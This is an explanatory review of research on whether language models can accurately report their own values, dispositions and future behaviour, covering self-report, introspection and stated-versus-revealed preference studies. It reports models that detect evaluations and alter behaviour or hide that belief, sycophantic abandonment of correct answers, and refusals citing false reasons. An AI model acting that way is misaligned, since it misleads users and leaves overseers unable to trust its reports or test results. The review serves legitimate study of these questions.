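# Do Language Models Know Their Own Values and Dispositions, and Can They Predict What They Would Do?

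## How a language model works and what it could report about itself

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask these assistants what they value, whether they would lie to protect someone, and what they would do if an employer's instruction broke the law. The assistants readily give fluent answers. To find out whether the answers are accurate, researchers compare a model's statements about itself with its behaviour, and in some experiments with the numbers inside it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use the term "self-report" for any statement a model produces about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour.

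### Inside the network

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The list goes through a series of layers, usually dozens. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, multiplies the numbers by stored numbers called weights, and passes the result on. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next.

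Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed while people use it. The largest openly downloadable models have trillions of weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a forward pass produces, and they change with every input. A lasting habit must therefore be stored in the weights, while the model's current computation appears in the activations. People can't understand either by looking at the raw numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information but opaque to human readers. To make activations readable, the researchers train two copies of the model: one turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

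To produce a reply, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how it picks. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2. At temperature 1, the program picks "yes" 80% of the time. At 0.5 it picks "yes" about 94% of the time, at 2 about 67% of the time, and at 0 it always picks "yes". At any temperature above zero, the same question can get different answers, so a claim like "this model gives in when users push back" describes how often it does so over many runs.

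The context window is the longest stretch of text that the model can take into account. It holds the current conversation and anything the developer has added, such as instructions or documents. It doesn't include other conversations, or any memory of how the model behaved in them, unless someone supplies a record. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is working that comes before the answer, and later forward passes take this text as input. A model can therefore learn something about itself from its own words, as a bystander could. *Introspection in LLMs* points out that once generated tokens go back into the model, it is hard to tell whether the model knows an internal state directly or has inferred it from the output.

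### From predicting text to playing an assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers make an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, code and forum threads, which produces a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. A base model thus learns to imitate many characters, real and invented.

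A pretrained model already works as a crude assistant if a developer formats the prompt as a dialogue between a user and a helpful Assistant, because a helpful reply is then the most likely continuation. In post-training, developers run the model on such dialogues and adjust its weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues think this refines one of the many characters the model can play, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this character. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the network has some agency of its own behind the character. If they are broadly right, the model answers a question addressed to "you" as the Assistant, and the answer may fit the character without being true of the network that produces it.

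Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model. Researchers on self-knowledge rely on it heavily because it lets them give a model a known habit and then ask the model about it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A low-rank adapter needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights frozen and trains only two thin grids of numbers. The program multiplies these two grids together and adds the product to one of the model's large grids of weights. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

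### Why developers want to ask

Developers learn how a model behaves mostly by testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) notes that behavioural evaluations cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Coverage is lowest for long tasks that involve tools or several parties, which are expensive to construct and difficult to measure faithfully. Each test must also be repeated many times. Estimating a rate near 10% to within two percentage points takes about 900 runs of a single situation. That is practical for a one-line quiz question but much less so for a simulated week of office work with email and a payment system, whereas asking the model what it would do takes one sentence.

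Tests can also mislead. According to CADE's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in real use. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, warns that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Asking a model about its conduct probably has the same problem, since a model that recognises a staged test may well recognise the question as a test too.

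Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that questionnaires, which are easy to run, help with safe deployment only if the answers reliably predict behaviour. Researchers usually express how well the answers predict behaviour as a correlation.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from +1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no such relation) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). For example, a model might forecast its error rates in many subjects, expecting more errors in law than in history and more in history than in algebra. If its measured error rates closely follow the same pattern, r is close to +1. If its forecasts are no better than a shuffled list, r is close to 0.

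The measure ignores whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low overall. A model that forecast exactly half its true error rate in every subject would still score a perfect +1, so Blandfort and Pawar also record how far off the forecasts are on average, and in which direction.

### States, tendencies and forecasts

Some models abandon a correct answer when the user objects and asks whether they are sure. This is a form of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. A researcher could ask such a model about its present state, its general tendency to give in, or what it would do in a future conversation, and the model would need different information to answer each question.

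Suppose the researcher asks, right after the objection, whether the model still believes its first answer is correct. This question is about the model's current state. The relevant information, if any exists, is in the activations from this conversation, and the model can report it accurately only if that information can influence what it writes, which it may not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their decoding method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which, by their interpretation, the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

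How often the model drops correct answers is a standing tendency, a rate over many conversations, none of which is in the context window. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of the response to one prompt is represented in the forward pass that produces the response, whereas a rate across contexts exists only as a policy in the weights and appears in no single forward pass. This is their interpretation of their results, and they did not measure it directly. It is consistent with how networks work, since a network can have a habit without storing a record of how often it occurs. To state the rate, the model would need a summary of its own behavior, either learned in training or included in the prompt.

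A model needs more than a rate from quiz questions to forecast what it would do. Suppose a user claims to be a senior physician, grows angry by the third message, and expects the model to enter a prescription itself. To predict whether it would hold to the correct drug dose, the model would have to know which features of a situation make it give way, and guess how the episode would unfold. It might be able to predict a single reply by working out the reply internally and then describing it. This is much less useful for a long task, because the fortieth step depends on what people and tools did in the previous thirty-nine.

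Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models abandoned correct answers under pushback in each subject of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and asked the models to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject. Its measured rates varied by subject, so at least some of the predictions were wrong. Identical predictions also don't rank the subjects, so their correlation with the measured rates is undefined. In the subject the paper uses as an illustration, the model also gave 0% when asked about a capable AI assistant instead of itself. An answer of 0% sounds like what a good assistant should say, and the model could have produced it without using any information about its own behavior.

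### Where fluent self-descriptions come from

Pre-training text contains an enormous amount of writing by people about their own moods, motives and principles, and now a good deal about AI assistants too. A model that predicts text well can produce such descriptions whether or not they are true of the model itself. A reader commenting on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* described learning to predict what people would answer if they introspected as training in acting.

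Sometimes a model's self-description is obviously borrowed from its training text. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. In a more contrived case, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model any such goal. These are anecdotes, and the last one depended on a leading prompt, so they don't show how often self-reports are false. They show that a confident and specific self-description can come from the training text alone.

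The newest models also make errors about themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked current Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the standing instructions that normally tell them. They identified the right family but did not know their tier or version. They also judged their own abilities poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lighter Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, and unrestricted access to the web and to tools for testing themselves barely changed these estimates. Variengien, who calls the results quick and experimental, suspects that text about earlier models shapes such self-descriptions more than the models' own behaviour does.

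Descriptions of a model can also shape its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect: after fine-tuning on third-person stories, assistants take on traits from human characters they resemble. A self-description that a model borrows from its training text may therefore be accurate because the same text shaped its behaviour. A match between the two does not by itself show that the model observed anything about itself.

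An interviewer cannot settle the matter by asking follow-up questions either. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. Genuine introspection is roughly an accurate report that depends on the state it describes, while confabulation is a plausible account that does not come from the true cause.

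### Perez and Long's proposal

Researchers have studied introspection in people and animals for over a century, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Work on introspection in language models is only a few years old. An early landmark is a proposal by Perez and Long, who wanted to know whether AI systems might have experiences or desires that matter morally (*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, 2023). They thought existing models' self-reports were worthless as evidence on this, because a model may write "I am in pain" in imitation of human text, and human raters may have rewarded or discouraged such sentences during post-training.

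Perez and Long proposed training models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers. Lin and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a model can learn to state in words how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and Perez and Long wanted to extend this to a much wider range of questions. These include whether the model knows the answer to a question, whether it wrote a given passage, which part of the input most influenced its answer, and how it would respond to a particular question. Researchers would then test the model on whole categories of question left out of training. Success on these would give some reason to trust its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as whether it has desires.

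However, a model could do well without looking inward. It might have read about its own architecture, or it might generate several answers and draw conclusions from them as an outsider would. Perez and Long therefore proposed filtering the training text and limiting how much step-by-step working the model may do before it answers. They also proposed training a comparison model in the same way, but on questions that need no self-knowledge, such as questions about the average accuracy on a maths exam instead of "your" average accuracy. If the model trained on questions about itself were more inclined than the comparison model to report some state, the difference would estimate the effect of introspective evidence.

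Perez and Long were not confident that the plan would work. Researchers often don't know the true answers to questions about a model's internal processes, and would need better tools for reading activations to find them. The training might also alter the states under study. One item on their list, what a model would respond to a given question, avoids the first problem because anyone can check it by asking the model that question. Later experimenters built on that item. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, names Perez and Long's paper first among the works that opened the subject. After re-running a year's worth of experiments on whether models notice changes to their activations, Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy".

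## Values and dispositions, and whether stated ones match choices

A model's statement that it is cautious or values honesty can be right or wrong only if some fact would make it true. For a claim about conduct, that fact is most naturally a disposition, meaning the rate at which the model behaves a certain way in a certain kind of situation. To check a claim such as "I give in when users push back", someone has to define pushback and decide how often the model must give in for the claim to be true. If the model says only that it gives in "sometimes", almost any rate would make the claim true.

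Psychologists define dispositions slightly differently, as the underlying tendencies that shape how people respond in social contexts. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition, under which the tendency causes the rate of a behavior. Researchers can measure a language model's rate directly but usually have to guess at the cause, so the rate is the safer standard for checking a self-report.

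### Tests that disturb what they test

Philosophers have a standard objection to defining a disposition by what something would do under given conditions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when it falls, because the foam only masks the fragility. A test can also create the tendency it is meant to detect. If a wire carries no current until a sensor detects someone touching it, "If you touched this wire, it would give you a shock" is true even though the wire is dead when left alone. The usual reply is to restrict the definition to normal conditions, but that doesn't settle which conditions are normal.

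Questions about a language model's values can fail to reveal its leanings, and they can also change how it behaves. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet general questions about principles and got neutral answers about 84% of the time, even though the prompts required it to choose one of two options. The same model took sides in concrete scenarios, so its neutral answers hid whatever leaning produced those choices. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model that rates a policy in a questionnaire tends to adopt that policy later in the same conversation without being told to. The questionnaire then causes part of the behaviour that researchers want to use it to predict. Normal conditions for a deployed assistant are presumably ordinary use, in which it has not just answered a questionnaire.

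### Values, preferences, goals and traits

A model has a preference between two options if it picks one more often than the other. A value is the weight the model gives to some feature of the options across many choices, whether or not it ever states that value. For example, a model that usually picks a frank reference letter over a flattering one prefers the frank letter. It values honesty if making any option more honest makes it more likely to pick that option.

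A goal is an outcome that the model works towards, changing its methods when one fails. A model could rank one outcome above another every time someone asks and still do nothing to bring about the higher-ranked one. A trait, such as impulsiveness, is a disposition that covers many kinds of situation.

Suppose a model advises people on their savings by recommending either a cautious fund or a risky one. It recommends the cautious fund 70% of the time when the question mentions protecting savings, and 30% of the time when the question mentions growing them. These choices leave it unclear whether the model values caution.

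The 50% average, which looks like indifference, depends on the mix of wordings. If nine in ten users ask about protection, the model recommends the cautious fund 66% of the time. If nine in ten ask about growth, it does so 34% of the time. One could also treat the two wordings as different situations, each with its own disposition. That is reasonable here, because someone who mentions growth may want more risk, but it would be much less reasonable if the wordings differed only in punctuation.

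A more informative test changes the feature that the value is about, in this case the possible loss on the risky fund. Suppose doubling that loss raises the cautious share from 30% to 50% under the growth wording and from 70% to 84% under the protection wording. The odds of a cautious choice then rise from 3:7 to 1:1 under the growth wording and from 7:3 to about 49:9 under the protection wording, a factor of 7/3 in both cases. The wording changes how cautious the model is to begin with, but doubling the loss has the same effect on the odds under both wordings. This model has a stable value concerning losses but no fixed level of caution. "Bigger possible losses make me more cautious" is therefore an accurate self-description under both wordings, whereas "I am a cautious adviser" is accurate only under the protection wording. If doubling the loss had changed nothing, the model could accurately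 report only that its choices depend on the wording.

### Whose values?

A question about a model's "values" could refer to the weights, the assistant character, or the model under a particular system prompt (a developer's standing instructions for a conversation). The weights determine how the model would behave under each possible prompt, and they can produce many characters, some honest and some dishonest, so they have no single set of values on their own. If Marks and colleagues are right that users mostly deal with the Assistant character, "I value honesty" is most naturally a claim about that character. If a company then instructs the same model to bargain hard and conceal its lowest price, the claim could become false in that deployment even though the weights haven't changed.

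Instructions about character seem to change what models say about themselves more easily than what they do. Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models 30 different character descriptions. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But when a model's self-reports had failed to predict its behaviour in a separate conversation, they still failed after it was given a character description. A developer who customises an assistant's persona and then interviews it may therefore get a self-description that doesn't match its behaviour.

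### Coherent preferences

The best-known evidence that models have stable preferences to report comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent.

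The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's choices by one scale. Their method gives each outcome a bell curve of utility with mean μ and variance σ², and predicts:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x's mean is one unit higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single noisy ranking accounts for the separate choices.

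The fit improved as models grew. Preferences also became more transitive, with fewer cycles in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the elicitation with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

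Some of these rankings conflict with the models' stated values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

The main objection is that the rankings depend on how researchers ask. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) found that whether a model shows a human-like structure of values depends on the prompt. Tang, Pan and colleagues, in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, also conclude that value rankings are not stable across prompting strategies. Forced-choice questions also hide indecision. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

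These objections limit the finding but don't overturn it. When a model in its default character must choose between two short descriptions, it chooses consistently, and that is a real disposition in a narrow kind of situation. Nor can we tell from a change in the rankings whether the weights behind them changed. As with the savings adviser, a new wording may only move the starting point.

Some evidence comes from inside the networks. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's activations, to predict the utilities. In larger models, the probes' predictions came close to matching the rankings fitted directly to choices. However, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that a probe might only detect that a task is a maths problem, in a model that happens to prefer maths problems. If the probe detects the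 model's evaluation of the task, its reading should change when the context changes which tasks the model prefers.

### Stated principles and concrete dilemmas

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. The distinction is less clear for language models, because both are usually text answers to a question. In most studies, a "revealed" preference is the choice a model makes in a more detailed scenario.

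Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, paraphrased each ten ways, and recorded how often a model endorsed a given principle. They then presented scenarios that varied one factor at a time and measured the deviation as

D = |P(principle given the context) − P(principle)|.

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At that level, a model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time in general might follow it in only a little over half of its choices in context. In one case, GPT-4.1 had to choose between a better-looking partner and a higher-earning one, and it chose looks when playing Peter but income when playing Kate. When the researchers asked why, its answer cited compatibility and did not mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

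Not every deviation is a false self-report, though. In the dating example, the general question was whether people, not the model, put attractiveness above financial success. Another general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. GPT-4.1 said yes but later declined to sacrifice two to save five. The researchers counted this as a deviation, but someone can consistently accept the first trade and reject the second.

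Chiu and colleagues built a larger test in 2025. According to *Mind the Gap*, they drew 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They turned 1,040 short questions, such as whether an AI would lie to save a sick child, into detailed dilemmas, ten from each. A model's choices produce wins and losses for the competing values, and Elo ratings, as used in chess, turn these into a ranking. Researchers can compare that ranking with the one the model gives when it chooses between the values in the abstract.

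Mahajan and colleagues made that comparison on 3,000 of the dilemmas, using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between ranks. When models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely, and Llama-3.1-405B's was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when models could abstain on the abstract questions and the researchers ranked values using only the decisive answers. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below because few decisive choices remained.

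With only 16 values, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Llama's score therefore went from no detectable relation to a fairly strong one, and the only change was that it could abstain on the abstract questions. Strong stated priorities probably carry over into dilemmas, while many of the weaker ones exist only because the models had to answer. When the researchers put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, a few small models became more consistent, but the Claude models became less consistent.

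### Advice and trade-offs

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with the advice they give. They reworded 155 items from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people should do so. They then generated 2,262 realistic dilemmas from these claims, each with one action that fits the claim and one that goes against it. They sampled 20 free-text answers per dilemma from each of 25 models and used another model to classify the recommendations.

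The comparison with self-ratings used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so a model had no obviously correct answer to choose over its stated tendency. Every model rated itself below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait.

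Taubenfeld and colleagues then tested whether each model gave more matching advice on the claims it agreed with more strongly. For several traits, stronger agreement went with less matching advice. The researchers treat this as a sign that the self-ratings don't predict behaviour, and they caution against reading it as a stable inverse relation that would let someone predict behaviour by flipping the ratings. The impulsiveness result is harder to interpret than it looks, because a 3 on a seven-point scale and a rate of 50% have no common unit. That problem doesn't affect the findings that self-ratings fail to rank models, or claims within a model, by behaviour.

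Medical decisions allow a stricter test, because an error has a cost that a model can state as a number. Ignoring the option to defer, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose a disease when

p × c(missed disease) > (1 − p) × c(false alarm),

where p is its estimate of the probability of disease. If it says a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose whenever p exceeds 10%. If it actually waits until 25%, its choices imply a ratio of only three.

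Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They asked GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for a probability and, separately, a decision. They then estimated the preferences that best explained each model's decisions and compared them with the preferences the model reported. The decisions were fairly consistent with some set of preferences, but all the models had difficulty describing those preferences accurately. The method assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports, but the conclusions did not change significantly when the researchers asked for the probability in other ways.

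This is close to the definition of a value as a weight, and it exposes an error that a questionnaire would miss. A model can correctly rank missing a disease as worse than a false alarm, yet badly misestimate how much more weight its own decisions give to the missed disease.

### Do preferences affect effort?

If a model's preferences were also goals, it should work harder for outcomes that it ranks highly. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five leading models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations in all 2,556 pairs. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly, and the two methods agreed closely (ρ between 0.91 and 0.92). They then measured several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations, without instructing the models to act on their preferences.

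| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to choose | ρ from 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | ρ from 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, ρ from 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
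| Completing multi-step tasks with tools to benefit a recipient | No significant effect in any model |

The near-perfect result for advice is less impressive than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are almost the same question. On the reading questions, which had nothing to do with the recipient, even the models that favoured preferred recipients did so by less than one percentage point. The null result on multi-step tasks does not rule out a small effect, because the test used ten recipients per model and ran each task five times for each recipient.

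The refusals are also evidence that some models do not always give their true reasons. These models sometimes declined a reading question, saying that answering would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was the recipient.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their longer work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts, for an imaginary competition. Each model received two prompts that differed only in whether the sponsor would fund an outcome near the top or near the bottom of that model's own ranking if the piece won. Language-model judges compared the pieces without seeing the prompts. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

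The models could vary the quality of their writing, and the judges could detect the difference. A piece written after an appeal to try hard beat one written without the appeal 76.8% of the time. When success would fund something harmful, the piece beat one with no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. But the models' own rankings had no visible influence on quality.

Other behaviour may be more sensitive to a model's preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. This need not contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result, which concerns how well models write, but it makes it unsafe to conclude that preferences never affect effort.

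Models' estimated preferences also poorly predict how they play games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about themselves, others and the environment, then had them play three social dilemmas, games in which individual and shared interests conflict. Without any persona, the models favoured their own payoff more than the estimates predicted. Part of the gap may come from how precisely a model turns preferences into choices, which the method estimates separately. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, rankings drawn from 43,960 chat questions sometimes predicted behaviour on new questions, but not consistently.

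### Asking and acting in one conversation

Many earlier studies used the Big Five, a questionnaire on broad traits such as agreeableness. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific action above about 0.2, while a stated intention to perform that action correlates with it at about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore gave models both the Big Five and specific questions, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. They ran each of 11 models under 54 settings, with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts, and checked whether the models' answers and behaviour changed together.

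Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing about the models' behaviour. The specific questions did much better when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task, with correlations of 0.67 for honesty about confidence and 0.47 for sycophancy. In separate conversations, the honesty correlation fell only to 0.53, but the sycophancy correlation vanished, at −0.07. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but their sycophantic behaviour changed when the questionnaire was not in the conversation, and its correlation across the two arrangements was −0.02. The earlier agreement on sycophancy came from the model reading its own answers.

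For implicit bias, stated intentions and behavior were negatively correlated, at −0.59 when measured in one conversation and −0.66 in separate conversations. Models produced more stereotyped associations under settings in which they expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to a common origin in training, since neither answer could have influenced the other in separate conversations. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The design measures whether small changes in one model's self-reports and behavior occur together, so it can't show whether the model is right about how often it usually behaves a certain way, which forecasting studies test.

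### Why agreement is not access

Suppose a model says it favours a certain charity and then recommends that charity in a separate conversation. A developer could use the statement to predict the recommendation, but the match doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its values, because the same training text could have shaped both. To show privileged access, the model's reports would have to predict its choices better than an equally informed outsider could.

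A mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices is also ambiguous, because it doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks self-knowledge. The statement may be true of the Assistant character, while the test examined the model under an unusual prompt. The model may have no stable disposition to report, as with sycophancy when the behaviour changed between conversations. It may also be reporting an aim it fails to meet, like a person who sincerely intends to exercise but doesn't. Human intentions correlate only modestly with actions, yet few would conclude that people have no access to their intentions.

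Training can also stop a model from reporting information it still encodes. GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities because developers rewarded that answer, regardless of what the rest of the network encodes. The probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained suggest that larger models' activations contain information about their preferences. A false denial could mean that this information never reaches the part of the computation that answers questions about the model itself, or that it does but training has taught the model to say something else.

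## What counts as introspection

Researchers disagree about what a self-report needs, besides accuracy, to count as introspective. Under one definition, a model introspects when it correctly guesses one of its settings from its own writing. Under another, a model might not be introspecting even if it reliably detected changes to its own activations.

### How people know their own minds

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as introspection in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states. Few philosophers would use the word for a process that works equally well on other people's minds, such as noticing one's own angry face in a mirror. Many also require the process to be fairly direct, to detect a state that already exists, and to take some special effort, but each of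 these three conditions has opponents.

Introspection in the philosophers' sense is restricted to current states, whereas how often a model gives in to pushback is a rate over many conversations. According to the same encyclopedia, philosophers generally don't think people can introspect their character traits directly. A model that correctly reports a standing disposition may therefore know something about itself without introspecting in this sense.

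Theories of how people know their own minds fall into three main families. In inner-sense theories, which go back to Locke and Kant, people have something like an internal sense organ that scans the mind's own states. In transparency theories, someone asked whether she believes it will rain answers by thinking about the weather, without examining her beliefs. According to inferential theories, people work out their own states much as they work out other people's, from behaviour and a general theory of how minds work. A woman might conclude that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town for it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik supports this view with evidence that children learn to attribute false beliefs to themselves and to others at the same age.

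Each family has a rough counterpart in a language model. One part of the network might represent what another part is doing. A model asked whether it thinks Canberra is the capital of Australia might simply answer the geography question. A model might also draw conclusions from its own earlier output, as any other reader could.

The best-known evidence for the inferential view comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. PsyBlog's *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* recounts that they preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and they denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another study, people who heard that a job applicant had spilled coffee during the interview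 judged the applicant's flexibility differently, without realising that the coffee had affected them. People's explanations for their own judgements closely matched what outside observers guessed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes, and often explain their choices with a plausible theory instead.

GPT-4.1 did something similar when it explained its dating choices by compatibility, although only the chooser's name and gender had changed. But neither case shows that the chooser was wrong about which option it preferred. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that people know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty, and doubted only that people know the causes. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply to the stockings study, argues that sceptical readings of the study misidentify the proper targets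 of introspection. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the original paper's legacy "mixed", having found many citations but no research programme continuing its work. Researchers should therefore test language models on "what would you choose?" separately from "why?", since a model could answer the first correctly and invent its answer to the second.

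### Faithful and grounded reports

A self-report is faithful if it matches the model's actual behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both. They use the term "correct confabulator" for a model whose self-reports are faithful but not grounded.

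Suppose an assistant gives cautious investment advice and was trained on text describing it as cautious. When asked, it says "I am a cautious adviser", which is true. A developer then fine-tunes it on examples of risky advice that never mention caution or risk. A grounded self-report should change along with the advice, whereas a correct confabulator will probably go on calling itself cautious. Before the fine-tuning, the two kinds of model could give exactly the same answers.

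A report can also be grounded without being faithful. A model that always states half its true error rate is wrong every time, but its answer rises and falls with the true rate, and a developer who notices the pattern can correct for it. To establish grounding, researchers must change the internal process and see whether the report changes, or find that the same part of the network drives both the report and the behaviour.

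### The lightweight definition and the temperature test

Three cases bring out the differences between the main definitions of introspection in language models:

- A model states its own name, for example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI".
- A model writes a sentence and infers from its style whether its sampling temperature is high or low.
- A rule inside a network prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of an activation, meaning the overall size of its list of numbers, passes a threshold.

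The last case is a thought experiment from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the least demanding definition. A self-report counts as introspective if the report accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Comșa and Shanahan call this definition "lightweight" because it doesn't require the model's knowledge to be direct or private. It fits inferential theories of human self-knowledge, which hold that people also learn about themselves by observing what they do.

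The definition still excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote it, the account included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not read aloud and was most plausibly imitating human writers. A model's report of its own name is also excluded if it only repeats what developers put in the training data or prompt.

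Comșa and Shanahan gave an example of a model's report about its own temperature that counts as introspection. They asked the older Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the style, and the model reasoned about the style to reach its answer, so the temperature was causally linked to the report. Comșa and Shanahan offered these as illustrations, and noted that the model's judgement was not always correct.

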